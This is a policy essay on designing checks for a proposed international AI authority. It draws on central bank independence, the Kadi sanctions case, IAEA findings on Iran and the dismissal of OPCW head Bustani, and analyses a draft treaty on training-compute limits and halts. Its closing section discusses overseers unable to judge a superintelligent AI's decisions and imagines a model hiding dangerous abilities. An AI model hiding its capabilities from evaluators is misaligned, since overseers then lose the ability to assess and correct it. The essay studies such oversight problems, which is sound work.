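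A panel of the president's appointees breaches Pettit's rule that nobody should be judge in their own cause, so Cook's real protection is that a court can review the result. Court review has kept her in office for more than fifteen months, but it survived by a single vote, and the justices did not decide whether the alleged fraud, which predates her time at the Fed, would be cause for removal.

Congress can still rewrite the Fed's statute, so protecting Cook from the president does not put the Fed beyond popular control. Americans once had even firmer control over their central banks. Congress chartered the first two national banks for twenty years each. It let the first charter lapse in 1811, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second. Voters then re-elected him easily. Roberts blames the financial panics that followed partly on Jackson's campaign against the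 bank. If Roberts is right, Americans used their control unwisely, but on Pettit's view they were not dominated.

### From interest rates to AI models

Shadow principals would probably have more influence over an AI regulator than over a central bank, because a handful of developers employ many of the experts and pay very well. An evaluator who hopes to join one of these developers has a reason to be lenient. Banning such moves would help, but would also discourage good people from working for the regulator.

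The ECB's letters suggest another danger. If a country's hospitals depended on a model that an international AI authority had halted, the authority could offer to lift the halt in return for changes to the country's privacy or trade laws. The government would find the offer as hard to refuse as Berlusconi did, even if it had the right to an appeal that would take two years.

Governments that regulate AI also face a version of the temptation to inflate. A government may sincerely promise to block any model that fails a safety test, but it will want to make an exception when its own country's leading developer fails and a foreign rival is about to release something better. Developers who foresee this have less reason to spend money on safety. An insulated regulator could make the promise more credible, as an independent central bank does with a promise to keep inflation low.

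An international AI authority would be harder to judge by its results than a central bank. Statisticians outside the ECB measure inflation every month, and anyone can compare the figure with the bank's 2 per cent target. When inflation in the euro area reached 10.6 per cent in October 2022, outsiders could see for themselves that the bank had missed its target. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a year without a disaster may mean that the regulator did well, that it was lucky or that the danger was smaller than people feared. Substitute measures can mislead. For example, the number of reported incidents would fall if models became safer, but also if developers stopped reporting them.

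Researchers also lack comparable data on international AI authorities. Adolph could compare dozens of central banks, and Bolhuis and colleagues had 132 changes of governor to study, but no international AI authority has made a binding decision. The systems such an authority would regulate also change so fast that lessons from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

These differences weaken the case for insulation by central bankers' own standards. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review in The American Interest, discusses Paul Tucker's book on when elected politicians should delegate to insulated agencies. Tucker, who spent thirty years at the Bank of England before writing the book, sets conditions for delegation. They include that legislators can specify the goal, that society's preferences about it are fairly stable, that the regulator's tools are known to work, and that the regulator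 will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Monetary policy meets these conditions imperfectly, as Adolph's figures on household incomes suggest. A regulator that decided how much risk to accept from frontier AI would meet hardly any of them.

A body that only ran tests using an agreed method and published the results would come much closer. It could be as independent as a statistics office, while people who answer to the public decided what to do about a model that failed.

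American law supports the same conclusion. Roberts based the Fed's protection on the long history of independent central banking, and added in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Congress therefore could not safely assume that an AI regulator placed inside the Fed would keep its independence from the president.

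## What binding international bodies show

Few worldwide bodies can give orders that governments must obey. The strongest is the United Nations Security Council. Five of its fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. Every UN member has promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, even if they conflict with another treaty, and no court can annul them.

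An international AI authority would almost certainly have less power than that. But people and governments have tried to contest decisions by the Council and by two agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites, and the rulings and official records from those disputes are public.

### Yassin Kadi and the terrorism list

In 1999 the UN Security Council set up a committee to list people and organisations linked to the Taliban, and it later extended the list to those linked to al-Qaeda. Every country must freeze the money of anyone on the list. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, which decides by consensus, so for years any one of them could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal.

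On 12 October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US Treasury designated Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a terrorist. The committee listed him five days later at the United States' request, and the European Union froze his funds two days after that. Kadi denied any link with terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence or even told him the reasons.

Kadi had no real way to appeal within the UN. A listed person had to persuade a government to request their removal from the list. In 2007 the UN opened an office that accepted requests from listed people, but it mainly passed those requests on to governments. The United States, which had accused Kadi, sat on the committee and could by itself block his removal. This clearly breached Pettit's rule that nobody should be judge in their own cause.

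Kadi could not sue the UN, which has immunity in national courts, so in December 2001 he challenged the European regulation that froze his funds. The EU's General Court rejected his case in 2005, reasoning that the EU had to obey the Security Council, so judging the regulation would mean judging the Council.

The EU's highest court disagreed on 3 September 2008, ruling that European laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision (Court of Justice of the European Communities, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation*, 2008). The judges accepted that the authorities could not have warned Kadi before freezing his money, since he might have moved it, but said they should have given him their reasons soon afterwards and listened to his reply. The court cancelled the regulation as it applied to him but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the authorities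 could correct their mistakes.

At first his victory changed very little. The UN committee supplied a summary of its reasons, and the European Commission sent it to Kadi and read his comments. On 28 November, a few days before the deadline, the Commission froze his funds again. Its only evidence was the summary. The General Court cancelled this freeze too, in September 2010. The Commission, the EU's governments acting together and Britain appealed, and twelve other member states supported them. Kadi's funds stayed frozen during the appeal.

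The authorities lost their case against Kadi on 18 July 2013. In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013), the judges found most of the reasons given against him specific enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them. The court put the burden of proof on the authorities, though one proven reason would have been enough to uphold their decision. Judges could examine secret evidence and decide whether it had to stay secret. If the authorities could not obtain evidence from the UN or the country that held it, the court would decide without it. This gave governments a reason to share what they knew, because an accusation without evidence would probably fail.

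### The Ombudsperson and the reversed default

By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list through a different procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines listed people's requests to be removed. She collects information from governments, discusses the case with the person who made the request, and reports to the committee. For the first year and a half, however, the committee could remove a name only by consensus, so any one member could ignore her report and block the removal.

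Until June 2011, one objecting member could keep a person on the list. The Security Council then changed the rule so that a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Council.

The referral is a weak point because a permanent member could use its veto in the Council to hold up a removal, though it would have to do so more openly than in the committee. By the time the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, left office in 2015, the committee had not overridden any of her recommendations to remove a name, and no member had referred one to the Council.

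Kadi's case suggests the change mattered. The committee reviewed his listing in October 2009 and kept him on the list. It removed him on 5 October 2012, after considering the Ombudsperson's report, as the United Nations announced in *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012). The EU took him off its own list later that month. The United States kept him on its list for two more years, so it had probably not decided he was innocent. Under the old rule, the United States could have kept him on the UN list without any other country's support.

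The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reports that it had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024. Of the 102 it had fully processed, 71 succeeded and 31 failed, and the successful petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. A success rate of about 70 per cent is high for challenges to a security decision. The rate does not measure how many listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a good enough reason to list someone today, and some petitioners may have left a group they once belonged to. People with strong cases are also more likely to apply. Still, the successful petitioners got the result changed, unlike many of the successful challengers in Seidenfeld's account of American agencies.

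In 2013 the judges thought the UN procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection. A court can declare a listing unlawful from the start, which may help restore the person's reputation, while the Ombudsperson can only get the name removed for the future. If she recommends keeping someone on the list, that person has no independent body to appeal to.

The Council also limited the procedure to one list. On the day it reversed the default, it moved people linked to the Taliban to a separate list, and they lost access to the Ombudsperson. Her office exists only while the Council keeps renewing its mandate, which runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

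The European courts' influence on the reform is harder to measure. They had no power over the UN, but if they kept cancelling asset freezes, listed people might eventually regain the use of their money in one of the world's largest financial markets, and the sanctions would lose much of their effect. The Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the 2008 judgment. A group of countries including Switzerland had been asking for fairer procedures for years, so the judges were not the only cause, but they gave the Council a practical reason to act.

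They also kept up the pressure afterwards. In *Falling Short*, Tzanakopoulos (2013) compares the European judges' approach to a German judicial doctrine called *Solange*, meaning "as long as". Courts will keep reviewing the measures that carry out UN sanctions as long as the UN's own procedures do not protect people effectively. Their restraint is therefore conditional, much like Pettit's hands-off control, except that judges in other institutions hold the control. Like the German court's challenge to the European Central Bank, this probably works only for courts in places whose cooperation the international body needs.

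### Inspectors, a board of states and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Three bodies share the work of enforcing that promise:

- The agency's inspectors and their director general collect evidence and report what they find.
- The Board of Governors, which consists of 35 states, decides whether the evidence amounts to non-compliance.
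- The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions that every country must apply.

This protects a country from some obvious abuses, because an inspector who dislikes its government cannot punish it and a hostile government cannot write the inspectors' report. The inspectors' independence was valuable in March 2003, when the United States was accusing Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents supporting the accusation were not authentic. His independence let him correct the evidence, but it did not restrain the governments that ignored him, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

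Iran has been through the whole procedure. In February 2006 the Board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities, and Russia and China voted in favour. With Russian and Chinese support, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions.

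The deal also reversed the default, this time in favour of punishment. If one of the countries in the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions because it did not require a Council vote, and only four members voted to keep the sanctions suspended. Both countries had accepted the rule in 2015, when its effect on Iran was still hypothetical.

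### The June 2025 resolution and Iran's complaint

By then the Board had made a new finding against Iran. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at places where Iran had never declared any nuclear work. The director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran's undeclared nuclear material and activities at three of them were part of a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 were non-compliance. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), added that the matter was within the Security Council's competence but postponed the decision on reporting it to the Council.

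The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and 19 states voted for it. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 states abstained and two could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran called it a "political resolution" and said it would build another enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States later joined the attacks.

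Iran's complaint of bias is partly right. The Board's members are governments, which consider their alliances when they vote. The four that drafted the resolution had pressured Iran for years. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty that obliges Iran to accept these inspections. But the Board was relying on six years of inspectors' work and had already passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, and its members' hostility to Iran does not explain how the uranium got there.

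Iran's better complaint, which it made less often, was that it could not appeal the finding to anyone independent. Its agreement with the agency sends most disputes to arbitrators but makes an exception for the Board's findings of non-compliance. Iran could try to influence the decision by arguing its case before the Board, but the states that made the decision also had the final say on whether it was right.

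Iran could, however, retaliate against the inspectors. In late June 2025 its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which Iran accused of failing to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). That autumn the two sides agreed how inspections of the bombed sites might resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another critical resolution on 20 November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The agency's rules separated inspecting from judging, but Iran treated the inspectors and the Board as one opponent.

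A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility" and that the attacks made safe inspections impossible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). A deputy foreign minister said the countries attacking Iran's sites were using the resulting disruption as a pretext for the vote. He was right that the attacks had disrupted inspections, but the dispute over the uranium traces began years before the attacks.

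The Security Council discussed Iran on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the four Western governments told the Board that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning. Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that the inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, an undamaged power station. Nobody outside Iran has verified what became of its highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms, which Grossi said could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

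Support from Russia and China protects Iran from new UN sanctions. Both voted to punish it in 2006 and oppose doing so now, though the Security Council's rules have not changed. In Guillery's terms, Iran depends on a third party's goodwill, so it has a reason to keep both governments happy. Ordinary Iranians have even less protection, because they suffer from the sanctions but cannot vote out their own rulers or the Council's members.

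The division of functions stopped the agency from dominating Iran. Almost fifteen months passed between a finding of non-compliance and a report, and the report may lead to nothing. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without needing a finding or a vote. Careful limits on an international body therefore do little to help a country whose main danger is another state acting alone, and they can leave its neighbours without the inspections they were relying on.

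### The removal of José Bustani

The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 2005, but found too little support and dropped its opposition. In 2002 it had succeeded in having José Bustani removed. Bustani was a Brazilian diplomat and the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The OPCW's member states appointed Bustani in 1997, and in 2000 they renewed his term until May 2005 without a dissenting vote. The treaty forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign. The United States accused him of managing money badly, hiding information and damaging staff morale. Bustani rejected the charges and has said that the Americans really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty,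 which would have let his inspectors look for chemical weapons there and weakened the case for an invasion. American officials have denied this.

On 21 March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed the support of two thirds of all the council's members and failed, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special meeting of the full membership, where abstentions did not count towards the total. On 22 April that meeting dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the governments present voted to remove him.

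The states that had appointed Bustani could also dismiss him, so he was not the unremovable expert that critics of insulated bodies fear. But it is unclear whether his dismissal was the popular control that neo-republicans want, even in the limited form possible in an international body. Bustani said the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, had threatened to withhold its money if he stayed. If that is true, some governments may have voted to save the organisation from a financial crisis rather than because they thought he had done wrong. The official decision gave no reason except a "lack of confidence", so nobody could check why governments had voted for it.

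In July 2002 Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW had agreed to let the tribunal hear staff complaints, but argued that its director-general was not staff and that his removal was a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232* (ILO Administrative Tribunal), delivered on 16 July 2003, the judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an international official's term early is an administrative decision, even when the motives are political, and that the official is entitled to have it reviewed.

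The judges allowed member states to dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, after a fair procedure in which the official can put his case to an independent and impartial body. But they reasoned that if states could dismiss him whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Roberts later reasoned similarly in *Trump v. Cook*.

The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. He had asked for a million euros, which he meant to give to the organisation's work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back. By the time of the judgment, his successor had been in post for about a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq four months earlier. Bustani lost his post on the day of the vote, unlike Lisa Cook, who kept hers while the courts heard her case.

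Bustani also won on narrow grounds. *Casenote*, an article on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. The tribunal could protect his contract, and through it some of his independence, but it had no authority to consider whether the United States had gained improper control over chemical weapons inspections.

### Speed and the source of the check

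| | Kadi | Iran | Bustani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the power | A committee of the Security Council's members | The Board over findings, the Security Council over sanctions | The OPCW's member states, with the United States leading |
| Who could contest it | At first only governments, later Kadi himself | Iran, but only before the states that would decide | Bustani, after he had lost his post |
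| Which check worked | The Ombudsperson, after pressure from European courts | The threat of a Russian or Chinese veto, against new sanctions | The tribunal, for compensation only |
| Where it came from | Inside the UN, after pressure from outside | Inside the Security Council but outside the agency | Outside the OPCW |
| How long it took | Nearly seven years to the first court victory, nearly eleven to removal from the list | No delay, but it lasts only while one of the two is willing to use its veto | Almost fifteen months from dismissal to judgment |

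Strong states got what they wanted much faster than the people who challenged them did. The United States needed five days to put Kadi on the UN list and less than eight weeks to remove Bustani after asking him to resign. The courts and the tribunal were careful and independent, but by the time they ruled, Kadi had lived with the freeze for years and Bustani's post had gone to someone else. The European authorities, not the judges, caused part of the delay by freezing Kadi's funds again after his first victory.

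The outside checks had some force because the international body either depended on outsiders or had accepted their authority. The UN needed European banks to apply its sanctions, and the OPCW had accepted the tribunal's authority over its staff. Iran had no similar hold over the Board. It could refuse entry to inspectors, which put pressure on the agency but also made Iran's claim of innocence harder to believe.

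Even so, the Ombudsperson has probably helped more people than the European courts did. Kadi's court victories never released his money. Even in Europe, the freeze ended because the UN had removed him from its list. Removal from that list ends the obligation to freeze a person's money everywhere, and the Ombudsperson has handled more than a hundred requests for it. The Council might never have created her office without pressure from judges it did not control, but her recommendations became hard to block only when the Council changed its voting rule.

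These disputes became well known because something went badly wrong, so they are not a fair sample of how international bodies behave. The nuclear agency has inspection agreements with more than 180 countries, and most of those countries have never been the subject of a critical resolution. This may be because the agency treats them fairly, or only because no powerful government has had a reason to turn it against them.

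## Which checks would restrain an international AI authority

No international AI authority exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a detailed treaty to create one, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, AI much better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until it is safe to build, which they think may take decades.

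The authority described in the draft would be far stronger than the institution that leaders proposed in September 2026. The draft presents its numbers as guesses and its text as something for governments to negotiate, so it would be unfair to treat every gap as deliberate. It is still a useful test because its fifteen articles specify who would do what.

### Who would decide

The treaty would limit the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) that developers may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would be illegal. Developers would need approval to use more than 10²², and training below that would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

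An Executive Council would make policy. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new measure. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either council member could veto the body's decisions.

| Task | Who would do it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Change the limits on training | The technical body | Either council member |
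| Approve a training run | An American and a Chinese inspector, who must both agree | Nobody |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Inspectors acceptable to both the inspected state and the state that asked | Either council member, in advance |
| Halt a training run | The technical body | Either council member |
| Punish a violation | The council, for example by calling for sanctions, or any member state, by sabotage or force | Either council member could block the council, but nobody could block a state in advance |
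| Hear complaints | The council, and only from states | Nobody |

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of this system for authoritarian ends, such as the concentration of AI chips in a few places, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is riskier, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards where governments gain new powers at home.

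They may be right about the present course, but that would show only that the authority dominates people less than the alternative. An authority created by a better treaty might dominate them even less.

### A developer told to stop

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a general-purpose assistant for French-speaking offices. It plans to use 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, that would take 100 Nvidia H100 chips about 58 days. France has joined the treaty but has no seat on the council.

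Before training starts, the company must give the technical body all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector then visit the data centre, and each must approve the run in writing. They must check that the company uses only techniques on an approved list, but either can also refuse or demand changes without giving a reason. The American might do so because she has a valid concern about the model or because she wants to protect an American competitor. The company could not tell which, and nobody could overrule her. The technical body also shares information about training runs with both governments. The treaty has rules against unauthorised copying, but the company would still have to trust two foreign governments with its secrets.

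The director-general may lower the limit immediately if she thinks that waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, but nothing in the text stops her from making the same change again on day 31.

Suppose both inspectors approve a training run, and on day 20 the technical body notices that the half-trained model is surprisingly good at finding weaknesses in software. The body may pause the run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and may keep it paused until it considers the run safe. This decision is the most open to abuse because the company can count its own operations to check whether it has broken the numerical limit, but cannot know in advance what officials will find worrisome. The officials also do not have to give reasons, hear the company's side or reconsider by any date.

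The company cannot appeal the pause, but France can complain to the council, which appointed the director-general. Either council member, the United States or China, could then veto the pause. An American developer could therefore ask its own government for help, while the French one has to hope for a favour from a foreign government. This is another example of the third-party problem, and it gives the company and France good reason to keep both governments happy.

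If the company resumes training anyway, France must stop it. If France does not, the council could call for sanctions or tell France to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, the treaty also allows any member state to sabotage or bomb the data centre if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be making such an attempt. The attacking state would judge the evidence for itself and publish a statement of its aims. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto any finding against itself.

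France would also find it hard to take back the power it had delegated, and the ability to do so was one of the four tests of whether delegation reduces domination. To withdraw, France would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Even then, other states could attack it if they believed it was building superintelligence.

### A narrow mandate and separate bodies

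A narrower mandate would name the abilities that justify a halt, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and the tests that reveal them. The Lyon company could then repeat a test and dispute the result. The mandate should also forbid unrelated conditions for lifting a halt, so that the authority could not use a halt to change a country's tax or privacy laws.

The disadvantage is that the list may omit a new danger. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because a ban on today's methods alone might encourage researchers to develop others that escape it.

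Fixed numbers also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The treaty restricts research to slow this trend. If the restrictions failed, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computing. Somebody has to be able to tighten the limit without waiting for every member state to ratify a change.

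One compromise would let the technical body lower the limit by up to a factor of three each year, to match the trend, and require a vote of all member states for any larger cut. The director-general would still need a temporary emergency power to respond to sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

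A narrow mandate does not restrain an authority that can widen it. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend any article by mutual agreement, while other members could only make recommendations. If amendments also needed the consent of most other members, the two governments could not, on their own, give the authority new powers over a country such as France. A randomly chosen panel of citizens from several countries could also consider how much risk the mandate should accept, but it would need the power to send proposals back.

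The technical body would maintain the list of approved techniques, watch the training, order the pause and decide when the danger had passed. Combining these tasks is a problem even under a good mandate, because if the staff had misjudged the Lyon model, they could end the pause only by admitting their own mistake.

The nuclear agency separates inspection from judgment, and an AI authority could go further. One office could write the tests, another could run them, and a separate panel could decide whether the results justified a halt. Officials could not then rewrite a rule to suit a case they had already decided. The arrangement would slow decisions and expose the company's secrets to more people, and each office could blame the others for a mistake. National institutes of the kind Komaitis proposes could repeat the tests as an outside check.

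### An outside tribunal and compensation

Scher and colleagues modelled their complaints procedure partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their draft has no equivalent provision. If a tribunal accepted cases directly from developers and from people who depend on a model, the Lyon company would no longer have to rely on any government's goodwill.

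The tribunal would need the power to cancel a halt and would have to act quickly. Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first court victory, but the Lyon company's training run would last less than two months. The halt should normally stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise the company could finish training before the tribunal ruled. A duty judge could decide within a few days whether there was enough evidence to continue the halt, and leave the full hearing for later. Quick decisions would produce more mistakes, and judges who know little about AI might defer to the technical body.

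The authority should give the company written reasons within days, because nobody can contest a decision without knowing the basis for it. If publishing the evidence would help criminals, the judges should see all of it and decide how much the company may see. The authority should also fund lawyers and independent testers for anyone who cannot afford them.

National courts could provide another check if the authority had to act through governments. If French officials enforced the halt, the company could challenge them in a French court, much as Kadi did in the European courts. But the treaty would also allow chips with remote switches, so the council could disable the chips itself if it could not verify compliance. The company would then have no French decision to challenge. A rule that only national authorities may carry out a halt would preserve this check, but it would also let a dangerous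 run continue if they refused to act.

Even a short halt can be expensive. In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them (Stan 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Scher and colleagues discuss paying the owners of AI chips that governments take over, but their treaty includes no compensation for a developer whose training the authority halts by mistake.

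Compensation would give officials a reason to check their evidence, and it might save a small company from bankruptcy. It could also make them hesitate to stop a dangerous run. To limit that risk, the authority could cover the cost of idle chips and staff but not lost profits, and pay only if the tribunal found that the evidence was inadequate when officials stopped the run. If payment depended on whether the model later proved harmless, the authority would have to pay for many reasonable precautions.

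Compensation cannot replace the other checks, though. A master who pays for the damage he does is still a master.

### Appointments and the UN's scientific panel

Under the draft, the director-general would serve four years and could serve a second term only if both council members agreed, so she would have a reason to avoid annoying either of them during her first term. The council could also dismiss her without giving a reason. A single longer term would remove the need to seek reappointment. The draft could also allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, after an independent hearing, which is roughly what the judges in Bustani's case required. With these changes, however, member states might have to keep an honest but ineffective director for years.

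Keeping an expert body independent of industry is harder. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an advisory body of forty experts, in August 2025.

Governments widely agreed that the UN's AI panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet four of its forty members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply its procedures. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest.

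The AI panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report included no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence, but they want public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Other bodies already have some of these safeguards. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps its declarations confidential but has a committee review them.

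The criticism sharpened on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Citizen Portal reported that a UN official had told journalists before the July report that the panel's founding rules required safeguards against such conflicts.

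A tie to a donor is weaker than a tie to an employer, and one biased member among forty can do limited harm through an advisory report. An authority that could halt a company's training runs would need stricter rules, because a single vote might be worth a lot of money to a competitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and working groups that could each include up to three experts with industry ties. An AI authority could use the same arrangement to draw on developers' knowledge without giving their employees a vote on halts.

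A milder rule that let people with industry ties vote except in cases about their own company would not be enough, because someone with shares in OpenAI could gain from a halt at Anthropic. They would also have to withdraw from cases about competitors, and there are so few frontier developers that this would exclude them from almost every case. It would be simpler not to appoint them. The authority would then lose some of the people who understand frontier models best and would have to pay enough to attract and keep others.

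### Expiry dates and a fifteen-state council

The pause on the Lyon model has no end date. An expiry date would make the authority justify the pause again at regular intervals, but its effect depends on how the council votes.

Suppose the council has fifteen member states with one vote each, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. If a halt lasts until the council cancels it, any six states can keep it in force by refusing to vote for cancellation, because the other nine are too few to cancel it. If a halt lapses unless the council renews it, any six can end it by refusing to vote for renewal. The number of states needed to block a decision is 15 minus the number of votes required to pass it, plus one.

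| Votes needed for a decision | States that can keep a halt alive if the council must vote to cancel it | States needed to keep it alive if the council must vote to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 |

The bottom row is the extreme case, like the UN's terrorism list before the Security Council reversed the default.

The default can change the outcome even when every state's position stays the same. For example, seven states might want the halt on the Lyon company to continue, while five want it to end and three abstain. If the council has to vote to cancel the halt, five votes are too few and the halt continues, but if it has to vote to renew the halt, seven votes are also too few and the halt ends.

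Powerful states can exploit either rule. With five reliable allies, the United States could use a renewal rule to free any American developer from a halt, or a cancellation rule to keep a foreign competitor halted indefinitely. A renewal rule therefore gives developers more protection from the authority, at the expense of everyone else's protection from developers.

Halting a training run by mistake is also easier to reverse than letting a halt lapse by mistake. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, so it loses only time and money. If a halt lapses and the developer finishes the model and releases it for download, nobody can recall the copies. This favours allowing longer halts, but it does not justify halts without an end date, because officials who never have to defend a halt again have little reason to lift it.

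A reasonable compromise would make a halt harder to continue the longer it lasts. The director-general could order one alone for fourteen days. The council could then extend it to sixty days by a majority of votes cast, and extending it further would take ten votes. In the example, the council would extend the Lyon company's halt at the first vote, by seven to five, but not at the second. The director-general should need new evidence to order the same halt again, because repeated orders could otherwise get around the time limits.

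A halt might also lapse because the council failed to meet or one government delayed the vote. To prevent this, the tribunal could have the power to extend a halt once, by a week. When a halt expires, training should resume under inspection. Another drawback of regular votes is that each one gives governments a chance to trade their support for unrelated favours.

Slow procedures could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for disputes between states because they hope governments will wait for a ruling before attacking. If a careful council took months, a frightened government might bomb the data centre instead. In that case, a faster and rougher procedure would have been safer for the company.

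### Overseers who cannot judge the decision

All these checks assume that somebody outside the authority can tell a good decision from a bad one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal power to override is not enough if the people who hold it can't use it in practice. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see whether it has met its inflation target and, with economists' help, follow its reasoning.

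Rost contrasts this with an imaginary superintelligent AI that governs one area of policy. It has a limited mandate, and humans must reauthorise it regularly and may suspend or replace it. Rost thinks it would still dominate them in Pettit's sense, even if it tried to do its job faithfully, because they could not judge when to use those powers.

Rost adds that the checks would no longer be independent of one another. Legislators can question and replace a central bank's governors even when the bank is secretive. If a regulator is far more capable than its overseers, openness, questioning and sanctions weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to assess the regulator's work.

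This argument is about an AI that governs, so it does not apply directly to an authority run by people. It would begin to apply if those people relied on AI to do their work. Suppose the technical body's AI examines the Lyon model and concludes that the model is hiding dangerous abilities. The inspectors cannot follow the analysis but trust the AI because it has been right before. The council consults the same AI before voting to renew the halt, and the tribunal's expert consults it too. Three bodies have then considered the company's case, but all have relied on one judgment that none could check.

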